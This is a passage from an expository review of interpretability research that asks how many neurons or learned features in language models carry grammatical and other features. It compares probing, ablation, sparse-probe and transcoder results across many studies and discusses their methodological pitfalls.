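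| Language model, German parts of speech | 92.3% | 67.2% | 16.9% | 90.4% | 76.5% |
| Language model, English semantic tags | 86.0% | 65.2% | 25.1% | 82.7% | 77.6% |

The bottom neurons reach 76% to 87% accuracy when the probe is retrained, so they carry much of the information. They seem almost useless without retraining because the unchanged probe gives them little weight. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the neurons, but unevenly.

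Retraining with only the top 10% of neurons gives higher accuracy than retraining with only the bottom 10%, by an average of 12.8 points in the translation model and 25.5 points in the language model. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the translation model distributes information more widely than the language model. They add that the architectures also differ, since the translation model processes each sentence in both directions and the language model in only one.

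A lookup table that gives each English word its most common part of speech is right 91.6% of the time, slightly more often than the probe on the translation model's top 20% of neurons. The lookup table is also slightly more accurate in French, at 92.8%. In these two languages, the keep test may mostly show that the neurons identify the word, from which the probe can infer the usual part of speech. For German and for semantic tags, the probe on the top neurons beats the lookup table by more than three percentage points.

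Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, added random neurons to the comparison. They studied four models of the time: BERT, XLNet, ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. Two of their tasks require more sentence structure. Chunking divides a sentence into phrases, and CCG tagging gives each word a detailed label for its role in the sentence. On all neurons, the probes reached 91% to 96%. This table shows their accuracy with the top 20% and with a random 20%, after zeroing the rest and without retraining:

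| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.2%, 28.5% | 92.3%, 58.2% | 92.0%, 48.4% | 83.0%, 30.8% |
| Semantic tags | 84.3%, 64.3% | 90.7%, 72.1% | 84.2%, 66.2% | 81.2%, 75.8% |
| Chunking | 89.0%, 75.8% | 89.2%, 75.3% | 87.6%, 79.4% | 82.5%, 70.2% |
| CCG tagging | 75.1%, 71.1% | 76.5%, 63.7% | 71.3%, 68.2% | 68.2%, 41.2% |

BERT's top neurons are 62 points more accurate than random ones at tagging parts of speech, but only 4 points more accurate at CCG tagging. Durrani and colleagues explain that complex tasks draw on information from more of the network, so many neurons are redundant.

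The large gaps for parts of speech are partly due to the method. The researchers chose λ₁ and λ₂ using a score that increases with the difference in accuracy between the top and bottom 20% of neurons, so they selected probes that concentrate their weight on few neurons. Without those neurons, a probe's accuracy falls sharply, regardless of how much information the other neurons contain.

### The smallest sufficient set

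Durrani and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of top neurons that matches the full network. They added neurons in steps of 1% and retrained the probe each time. The table gives the number of neurons at which accuracy came within about 0.5 points of the full network's, then the number for about 2 points:

| Task | BERT (9,984 neurons) | XLNet (9,984) | Transformer ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
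|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400, 250 | 400, 250 | 430, 215 | 368, 153 |
| Semantic tags | 400, 250 | 400, 400 | 716, 286 | 307, 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000, 600 | 1,000, 600 | 860, 430 | 983, 614 |
| CCG tagging | 1,500, 698 | 1,500, 734 | 2,365, 716 | 1,014, 675 |

Part-of-speech tagging requires about 4% of BERT's neurons, and CCG tagging about 15%. These shares depend strongly on the error threshold. For CCG tagging in the transformer version of ELMo, allowing 1.5 points more error reduces the set from a third of the network's neurons to a tenth.

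The number of neurons needed for a task varies less between models than model size does. Predicting parts of speech takes about 400 neurons whether the model has 3,072 or 9,984. The refitted heads for skin lesions similarly kept 80 to 100 units from layers of very different widths. These counts may depend more on how many inputs a probe needs for the task than on how widely the network spreads the information.

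The number of important neurons also differs between labels. Dalvi and colleagues counted the highest-weighted neurons that together make up a quarter of a label's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each had several dozen, while the end of a sentence had fewer than ten and the names of months only a couple. One reason could be that a noun can be any of thousands of words, so the probe has to recognise a more varied group.

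To check whether their probes merely memorised words, Durrani and colleagues gave every word a random label and trained the probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising. Using only the 400 selected neurons made memorising harder but didn't prevent it. The probe for parts of speech predicted the random labels with about 82% accuracy from all of BERT's neurons and about 64% from the selected ones, while its accuracy on the real labels stayed at 96%.

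These minimal sets have no matching test in which a probe retrains on equally many random neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, ran one on single layers of BERT, which have 768 neurons each. They selected neurons with several rankings, then trained a new probe to recognise each part of speech. "Lasso" and "ridge" rank neurons by the weights of a probe with only the λ₁ or only the λ₂ penalty, and IoU measures how well a neuron's high activations coincide with the property:

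| Selection | 30 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 95% | 98% |
| Lasso | 93% | 96% |
| Difference of averages | 92% | 96% |
| IoU | 91% | 95% |
| Random | 81% | 92% |

With 30 neurons, choosing by rank gives accuracy 10 to 14 points higher than choosing at random. With 100 neurons, or 13% of the layer, the advantage shrinks to between 3 and 6 points. If a study reported only that the top 100 neurons reach 96%, readers would greatly overestimate how much those neurons differ from the rest.

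### Good probes and bad rankings

The accuracy in a keep test depends on both the ranking and the probe, so Antverg and Belinkov tested each ranking with a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve. They ran these tests on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in M-BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages.

In slightly less than half of the combinations, every ranking beat a random order, as expected, which in turn beat a reversed ranking. In the rest, a suitable probe could make up for a random or even a reversed ranking. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate, but it also memorised more words. For some attributes, the activations did not follow the bell curves it assumes, and its accuracy fell as it received more neurons.

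With few neurons, even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own, but its own ranking worked better once more neurons were used. The Gaussian probe ranks neurons by adding one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most at that point, so it may miss neurons that are useful only in combination.

Antverg and Belinkov therefore proposed a ranking that needs no probe. They average each neuron's values over all words with a given label and rank the neurons by the difference between the averages:

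score = |average for one label − average for the other|

If there are more than two labels, the formula adds up the differences over all pairs. The ranking is quick to compute and makes memorising impossible. However, the formula doesn't divide the difference by the neuron's normal variation. A neuron that shifts by 2 but varies by 10 therefore ranks above one that shifts by 1 and varies by 0.5, although only the second would be a good detector by itself.

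This may be why the ranking gave slightly lower probe accuracy than the other two. But it was the most consistent across languages. The top 100 neurons for number (singular or plural) in Spanish and the top 100 in French had 70 in common, compared with the 13 expected by chance.

Fan and colleagues compared rankings without a probe, assuming that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods select it. The difference of averages agreed most with the other five methods. Its average overlap with them, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons on either list, was 0.27, compared with 0.02 for random lists. For two lists of 50 neurons, an overlap of 0.27 would mean about 21 shared neurons. Agreement is indirect evidence, since several methods could make the same mistake.

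### Why moving neurons works better than zeroing them

To find out which neurons M-BERT uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed its neurons and observed its output. The model only had to reproduce each word it was given, because they didn't hide any. In layer 2, they could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons to zero without changing the output. In layers 7 and 12, they could zero 200 to 300. The order in which they zeroed the neurons hardly mattered, and in some cases zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons changed the attribute more often than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

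When the researchers zeroed 80% to 90% of the neurons, the model made many errors, but most of its wrong answers were meaningless punctuation. It rarely produced the same word with a different gender or tense, which is the error it would make if the researchers had removed only the information about gender or tense.

They then tried moving the neurons instead. To change a word's grammatical gender from feminine to masculine, for example, they calculated

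new value = old value + α × (masculine average − feminine average)

for each selected neuron. The factor α is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked one in the selection. This table compares the two interventions for Spanish gender, using the top 50 neurons of layer 2:

| Intervention | Wrong word | Right word with the wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
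| Moved towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

A simplified model helps explain the difference. Suppose each of 100 neurons averages +1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones, and later layers add up their values. A feminine word then has a total of 100. Setting 20 neurons to zero lowers the total to 80, and setting them to the masculine average of −1 lowers it to 60, so the word still counts as feminine in both cases. Changing the answer takes a much larger shift. If the researchers move each of the 20 neurons in the masculine direction by four times the difference between the averages, each neuron's value becomes −7 and the total falls to −60.

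Zeroing these neurons removes evidence that the other neurons still supply, whereas moving them adds evidence for the wrong gender. A large α makes that evidence much stronger than any normal word would. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, larger values of α changed the attribute more often but also caused more unrelated errors. The 49% therefore doesn't mean that these 50 neurons normally determine the gender of half the words.

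The researchers also counted how many neurons they had to move before the rate of intended changes stopped rising. With the difference of averages, they had to move 30 to 120 of the 768 neurons, depending on the language, attribute and layer. Some attributes were much harder to change than others. For English tense, the rate reached 46% in layer 12 with 30 neurons, but for English number it was at most 17%, even with 110 neurons.

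In most of these tests on M-BERT, the difference of averages needed fewer neurons and changed the attribute more often than the probe-based rankings did. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that this method tends to select neurons the model uses. Part of its advantage comes from the test itself, because the method ranks neurons by the difference between their averages, and the intervention then moves each neuron by a multiple of that difference. The top-ranked neurons therefore move the most, and the lowest-ranked barely move. A fairer comparison would move every selection of neurons by the same total amount. On XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear probe's ranking did about as well as the difference of averages.

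### Removal tests in newer models

M-BERT has 12 layers and only reproduced words already in its input. More recent studies remove neurons from larger models and test how the models then continue or judge a sentence. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that determine whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb.

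The researchers used Integrated Gradients to measure how much each neuron contributed to the predicted word. In each of the 32 layers, they kept the 5% of neurons that contributed most to each prediction, then the 100 that appeared most often for each word class. They then used a statistical test to remove neurons that appeared about equally often for all four classes. This left 5,228 of 458,752 neurons, or 1.1%.

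Disabling them changed the class of the next word in 41.2% of cases on average, while disabling equally many random neurons in each layer changed it in 3.6%:

| Original word class | Selected neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

With 200 test sentences per class, chance can't explain such differences. It is less clear that the neurons are specific to grammar. Saki Norouzi and colleagues selected them from the neurons that most influence the output, and about four fifths of those candidates passed the statistical test. Removing any 5,228 influential neurons might disrupt the prediction enough to change the word class. A better control would remove neurons that are equally influential but unrelated to word class.

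The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the word class from 97 neurons in the last layer, and it was right 91% of the time. Always guessing the most common class would be right about 42% of the time. The classifier's input was a list of which neurons contributed most to the model's prediction, rather than the neurons' activations, and this list may already reflect the word the model was about to produce. The 91% is therefore not comparable to the accuracy of an ordinary probe.

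The ranking method can matter even more than whether the neurons are selected or random. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, a 2025 study of models that write programs, looked for neurons specific to one programming language. Removing the neurons selected for C++ lowered performance in that language by 85.9% with one ranking and by 3.6% with another. If removing neurons has little effect, the ranking may therefore have missed the important ones, even though the model has them.

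### When random units do almost as much damage

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) tests how the number of removed units affects the comparison. It uses seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical point. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so chance is 50%.

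For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to find the units in the model's main information channel whose activation strength differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then removed these units and measured accuracy on the other half. The table gives the average loss in percentage points:

| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
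| 1% of units set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% of units set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% of units set to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Removing the selected units does more than five times as much damage as removing random ones at 0.5%, but only 1.2 times as much at 5%. The additional units are presumably less specific to the phenomenon, and removing any 5% of units disrupts the whole model.

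The advantage also shrinks when the researchers replace units with an average value instead of zero, because replacing random units then does over three times as much damage. This increase is surprising, since an average value should usually disturb a model less. In five of the seven models, average activations were close to zero, so the two interventions were nearly the same. Most of the increase probably comes from the other two models, GPT-2 and Gemma.

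Losses also varied widely between models. Removing the top-ranked 1% of units lowered accuracy by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by an average of 3.9 in the other five models. DeepSeek lost 0.8 points, less than the seven models lost on average when random units were removed. The selections were stable, as lists made from two separate halves of the sentence pairs shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. But phenomena with more stable lists didn't show larger losses. A unit can respond reliably to a grammatical error without influencing the model's answer much.

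### Outlier units

A removal test can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the attribute. A few units in transformers have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue that methods based on activation differences can easily select these outliers, because large values tend to produce large differences. Setting an outlier to zero disrupts everything the model does, including grammar.

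Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, measured how severe this disruption can be by disabling two outlier coordinates in every layer of BERT and testing how well the model filled in missing words. Its loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53, which means the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 10% to about 1%. Disabling two random coordinates raised the loss only to 2.31, averaged over 1,000 random choices.

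Disabling the two outlier coordinates after training BERT on nine language tests lowered scores by 9 to 44 points, but disabling them before this training lowered scores by at most 2.9 points. BERT could therefore obtain any information stored in these coordinates from elsewhere, and the larger drop came mostly from disrupting a network that had adapted to their presence.

A few outliers could also explain why random removals become so harmful in the experiment by Kryvosheieva and colleagues. A model with 30 layers and two outlier coordinates in each layer has 60 outlier units. Removing a random 1% of all units removes at least one outlier 45% of the time, and removing 5% does so 95% of the time.

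Hanna and colleagues were criticizing an earlier study, whose method of selecting units Kryvosheieva and colleagues adapted. The newer study partly addresses the criticism. When the researchers randomly labeled sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the lists of units selected from two halves of the data shared only 1% of their units, so the method doesn't simply select the same units with large values every time. It also divides each unit's difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences by the unit's variation, which reduces the advantage of large values. But an outlier can still differ between the two kinds of sentences, and removing it would then cause damage far beyond grammar.

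Random units are a weak control for this problem because most of them are not outliers. Studies from 2026 use stricter controls. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone neurons" whose removal makes a language model collapse. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same kind of component did little damage. Removing neurons with unusually large parameters did more, but didn't cause a collapse. Large parameters alone therefore don't explain the effect, though a neuron can have large activations without large parameters.

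*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that damage near the end of a network is harder to repair because few layers remain to compensate. Removing random neurons from late layers therefore also does more harm, so a fair control has to remove random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones.

Selected neurons don't always matter more than an equal number of random ones. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared neurons selected on normal text with neurons selected on shuffled text. Removing the neurons on both lists harmed the Llama models much more than removing random neurons did. Removing the neurons selected only on normal text had weaker effects, and the models' predictions improved slightly in English and French.

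### Testing both removal and sufficiency

Hanna and colleagues add that a removal test can show only that some units are necessary. It can't show that they are sufficient, or that the researcher has found all the units involved. They therefore use a keep test that avoids zeros. To study agreement between subject and verb, they run a model on "The keys on the cabinet" and replace everything outside the selected part with its values from "The key on the cabinet". They measure

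share of performance kept = (m_kept − m_replaced) / (m_full − m_replaced)

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb form in the partly replaced, fully replaced and original networks. For subject-verb agreement, 0.71% of the connections in five models were enough on average to keep at least 85% of the performance.

This doesn't mean that 0.71% of the units are enough, because each connection links whole attention heads or MLP layers and can carry a signal spread over thousands of units. The rest of the network also still processes an almost identical sentence, so the selected connections supply only the difference between "key" and "keys".

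*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies both kinds of test to groups of neurons on a million prompts. A group explains a prompt if removing the group clearly changes the model's prediction, and keeping only the group and the neurons that are always active in the tested layers leaves the prediction nearly unchanged. The groups explained 9.94% of prompts. As a control, the researchers swapped neurons between groups within each layer, preserving each group's size and how often each neuron appeared. These shuffled groups still explained 2.91% of prompts.

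## How few neurons can detect a feature in a language model?

A single neuron can often detect a broad feature such as French text. Detecting a specific phrase such as "social security" takes several neurons, each of which also responds to many other phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns in 2023, when they probed seven Pythia models for more than 100 features. The features included parts of speech, programming languages, and facts about people, such as their occupation. The models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons.

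### Probes with at most k neurons

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe in which all but k weights are zero. Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In most of their datasets, between 11% and 26% of the examples had the feature. If a fifth of the examples have it, a probe that always outputs "yes" scores 0.33.

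The researchers first kept the 1,024 neurons in each layer whose average activations differed most between examples with and without the feature. They then narrowed these down with several methods. One of them, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on these, and repeats until only one is left. For small k, they also used an exact search that can prove no other set of k neurons fits the training data better. But they ran this search on only 50 candidates, and it often hit its one-minute limit, so it doesn't guarantee the best set in the layer.

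The table shows F1 on new examples, averaged over models and features:

| Selection | 1 neuron | 2 | 4 | 8 | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Difference of averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Weights of a probe on all candidates | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 s |

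Most of the score comes from the best single neuron, and adding seven more raises it by only 0.06 to 0.09. The simplest method scores nearly as well as the exact search. Each score comes from the best-performing layer, which inflates the scores in every row, probably most in the random row.

A few neurons were not enough to detect some features. Sparse probes did poorly at identifying false factual statements, and accuracy kept rising with more neurons until it reached 90% at about 1,024. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this larger probe detected unexpected words rather than false statements.

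### Early layers: neurons shared by many phrases

The researchers chose 21 word pairs that mean something different together than apart, such as "social security" and "prime factors". The probe had to distinguish each pair from text containing only one of its words. Many single neurons separated the two almost perfectly.

On a broader collection of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", probably the beginning of "Covenant". Across 10 billion words and word pieces, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

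In the model with one billion parameters, three neurons in the same layer respond to "social security". Each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the other phrases rarely activate all three, so the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from the rest of the text.

Each layer of this model has 8,192 neurons. It could store about 11 million two-word phrases in this way if each phrase raised three neurons by 1 and no two phrases shared more than one neuron. A phrase's three neurons would then add up to 3 when it appears, and to at most 1 when any other phrase does. This works because only one two-word phrase can end at any given word, so the effects of different phrases never add together.

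To check that single neurons matter, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons, and the single neurons were better detectors. They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In a simplified model that packs many phrases into few dimensions, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative bias terms, which keep them inactive unless the input is strong. This pattern is much stronger in the first quarter of Pythia's layers than in the rest. It is only indirect evidence of superposition, since other causes could produce it.

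### Middle layers: neurons for one context

Some individual neurons, however, respond to broad features of a text, such as its language. The researchers averaged each neuron's values over a whole passage and trained probes to recognise nine natural languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of text. They found "context neurons", mostly in the middle layers, each active almost only in one of these contexts. One responds to the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other programming languages.

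A possible reason is that a text's language matters for almost every word and can occur with almost any other feature. If "French" shared a neuron with another feature, the two would often interfere.

Silencing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, and hardly affected other languages. The largest model has 43 times as many neurons and the effect was 40 times smaller, so each neuron's effect was roughly proportional to its share of the network. This may be a coincidence. The larger model might have other neurons that carry the same information, or its later layers might recognise French from the words themselves.

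Gurnee and colleagues stress how hard it is to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. Their French neuron also responds to French names in text written in other languages, and many of their code neurons do not activate on code comments. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no sample of text would reveal it.

### What changes in larger models?

To compare model sizes, the researchers used adaptive thresholding to reduce each probe from 256 neurons to one. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same F1, but the features differed:

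- programming languages and facts about people became sparser;
- parts of speech and word pairs hardly changed;
- some of the simplest features of the text were sparser in the smallest models.

They suggest two opposing causes. Small models may lack room for less useful features, which get their own neuron only in larger models. Parts of speech are useful enough that even small models represent them. But a large model can also split a coarse feature into finer ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capital letters then needs more neurons in the large model, even though each neuron is more specialised.

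All seven models share the same design and training data, so the trends may not hold elsewhere.

### When several neurons do better than one

When one neuron detects a feature poorly and several detect it well, the feature may be in superposition, or it may just be made of other features. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players, whom a model could recognise by combining three neurons, one each for living people, women and soccer.

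Suppose that each of these neurons is perfect, that half of all soccer players are living, that half are women, and that the two properties are independent:

| Neurons in the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| soccer | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
| soccer, women | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| soccer, women, living | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

F1 rises from 0.40 to 1.00 although every neuron has exactly one meaning.

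A feature can also be a union of more specific features. If "athlete" covers five equally common sports, each with its own neuron, one neuron has a precision of 100% but a recall of 20%, for an F1 of 0.33. A probe that uses all five neurons has perfect precision and recall. A union is easy to recognise because only one of the five neurons is active for any one athlete.

Precision and recall help to interpret a neuron. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the label. High recall with low precision suggests something broader, but it can also mean that the neuron is polysemantic. All the neurons for word pairs had higher recall than precision. Telling whether such a neuron is broad or polysemantic requires checking what else activates it. Other soccer players would suggest a broader feature, while unrelated phrases would suggest a polysemantic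 neuron.

In the largest Pythia model, a search for passive verbs found a neuron active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. A search for verbs in general found a neuron active on most verbs but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category.

Polysemantic neurons can occur even in a network with random weights, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out, so they don't prove superposition on their own. The case for superposition in the early layers is stronger because it also rests on the argument that text contains far more phrases and names than a model has neurons.

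### Correlations in the probe's own data

A probe can pick up spurious attributes, as a classifier can. If its dataset contains only politicians and other people, a neuron for politics in general will look like a neuron for politicians. If the dataset contains politicians and random words, a neuron for people may look like a neuron for politicians.

A neuron can seem to detect a rare feature but activate mostly on something else. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. In the full text, however, less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

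For example, suppose the neuron responds to every word of a title or heading, and that one word in 1,000 belongs to a title and one in 500 to a heading. A probe dataset with 1,000 title words and 3,000 random other words would include about six heading words, so the neuron's precision would be 99%, compared with 33% in the papers themselves.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar problems in probes that use a few features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. One probe, trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance, then tested the probe on sentences whose language they had changed. With only the most relevant feature, the probe's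 AUC was 0.024 higher than with all eight. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) Removing less relevant features also raised the AUC by 0.052 on a second task, but a third task seemed to need all eight.

### How many neurons does a whole computation need?

A neuron that detects a feature may have little influence on the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, therefore looked for the smallest set of neurons that lets Llama 3.1 8B produce the right verb, such as "are" after "The parents". They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between "The parents" and "The parent" by its estimated influence on which verb the model produces. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all others to their average activations.

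About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of that preference. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because this total counts a neuron twice if it appears at two positions in the sentence.

This is strong evidence that a narrow decision can depend on few neurons, but the test is easy. The sentences follow four templates, the model's attention heads keep working normally, and the 200 neurons supply only the difference between singular and plural.

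The number of units needed also depends on which units are used and how they are ranked. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many when they used the coordinates of the MLP layers' output instead of the neurons inside those layers. This fits the earlier finding that single coordinates of a model's main information channel are little better than random mixtures. Ranking neurons with Integrated Gradients also required more of them than ranking with the new method.

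For a two-step question, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions to select 23 of them by hand and sort them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. Changing just one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

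### Do learned features separate concepts better?

If each neuron responds to many features, a sparse autoencoder should provide units that each respond to fewer. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-2-2B in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each concept, such as a part of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They divided the number of units on every list by the number on at least one list.

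For four parts of speech, this overlap was about 38% in the model itself and 18% in a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features. An overlap of 38% means that between 36 and 57 of each concept's 80 units were on all four lists. For 14 categories of encyclopedia article, the overlap in the model was nearly 9%.

We can infer little from these figures about the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied, because the units are coordinates of the main information channel. Outlier units are also more likely to appear on the lists, and could be on every list without representing any of the concepts.

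Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also measured how well each unit's full range of values separates the concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For parts of speech, the average score was 0.34 in the model, 0.54 in the autoencoder with 16,000 features and 0.60 in one with 65,000. But a unit that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, and a rarely active feature can meet this condition by chance.

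The autoencoders' advantage appeared in practice only when the interventions were gentle. When the researchers dampened each value according to how likely it was to come from the target concept, the concept was easier to remove selectively from the autoencoders than from the model in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set units to zero instead, this was true in only 19 of 40.

The difference is small for MLP neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of units on a standard benchmark. The table gives the accuracy of sparse probes in a middle layer. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

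| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 84.6% | 87.9% |
| Transcoder | 85.4% | not given |
| Neurons | 82.7% | 87.6% |
| Only the ten most active neurons at each word | 76.8% | 83.2% |
| Model with random weights | 79.8% | 83.7% |

In the last row, an untrained model scores within four points of the trained neurons, probably because random weights still preserve information about which words are in the text, and those words often reveal the answer. High accuracy with a few units is therefore weak evidence that training gave those units a meaning.

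Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on all coordinates of Gemma-2-9B's residual stream, using 113 tasks. They chose the best method for each task on separate validation data. Adding the autoencoder probes to the options changed the choice for 14 tasks and slightly lowered average performance. The autoencoder features also didn't help when data was scarce or labels were wrong.

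### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Part of the reason may be that many learned features are close copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match).

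About two thirds of the way through the models, neuron features accounted for 38% to 83% of all feature activations. They made up a much smaller share of the features, but they were active far more often than the rest. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of features that were neuron features rose from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. Larger models have more neurons to copy, while these transcoders were all the same size. Neuron features were rare in early layers, which fits the finding that many phrases share the neurons there.

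The match holds mainly for a neuron's strongest activations. The researchers showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit another excerpt belonged to. With the strongest excerpts, the model did about as well for neurons as for transcoder features, but with excerpts from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse for neurons. A typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder seems to keep the clear part of the neuron's response and drop much of the rest.

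Features that didn't match a neuron were less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both, and almost half of these matched a neuron. But the number of features that match a neuron also depends on the training method. Starting the transcoder from the neurons' weights raised the share of features whose input weights resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92%.

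Shabalin and Piotrowski also repeated the probing test on the same 113 tasks, with neurons and transcoder features in place of autoencoder features. They counted a neuron's positive and negative values as separate units. The table gives the average AUC for neurons, then for transcoder features:

| Model | 1 unit | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883, 0.843 | 0.908, 0.888 | 0.925, 0.911 |
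| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877, 0.849 | 0.899, 0.888 | 0.919, 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876, 0.829 | 0.902, 0.877 | 0.921, 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872, 0.802 | 0.897, 0.854 | 0.913, 0.882 |

Neurons scored highest in every model, but the researchers chose the best layer for each task using the test data, which makes all these scores somewhat too high.

Phrases were the exception. For 1,500 word pairs, the average AUC of single neurons ranged from 0.85 to 0.89 across the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for transcoder features. The text that most activated the chosen unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. As with "social security", a neuron can help detect a phrase without being specific to it.

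The transcoder may get its cleaner features by combining neurons. In one example, three polysemantic neurons in Gemma 3 4B were active for the colour red, while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such features.

Newer designs may rely less on shared neurons. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of its many small MLP blocks and so can have far more neurons. Among the neurons in these blocks, the strongest example contained the word pair in 20.1% of cases.

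## How many units carry gender and identity words?

Gender is a common spurious attribute in text, as are the identity words that mislead toxicity classifiers. A language model may, for example, associate nurses with women. Researchers have looked for the units responsible in classifiers and in generative models, which continue a text by predicting its next word. Their results range from a handful of neurons to most of a layer, depending on the network and the method. In one face-recognition network, gender is spread widely across the units even though nobody trained the network to recognize it.

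### Gender in a face-recognition network

In the network that Parde and colleagues studied, gender significantly affects 71.5% of the 512 penultimate units but explains only 0.45% of a typical unit's variance. To see how many units it takes to recognise gender, they also drew 50 random groups of units at each size, from 256 down to 2, and trained a new classifier on each group. Accuracy was 91.1% with all 512 units, compared with 57% for always answering "man", and fell steadily as the groups became smaller.

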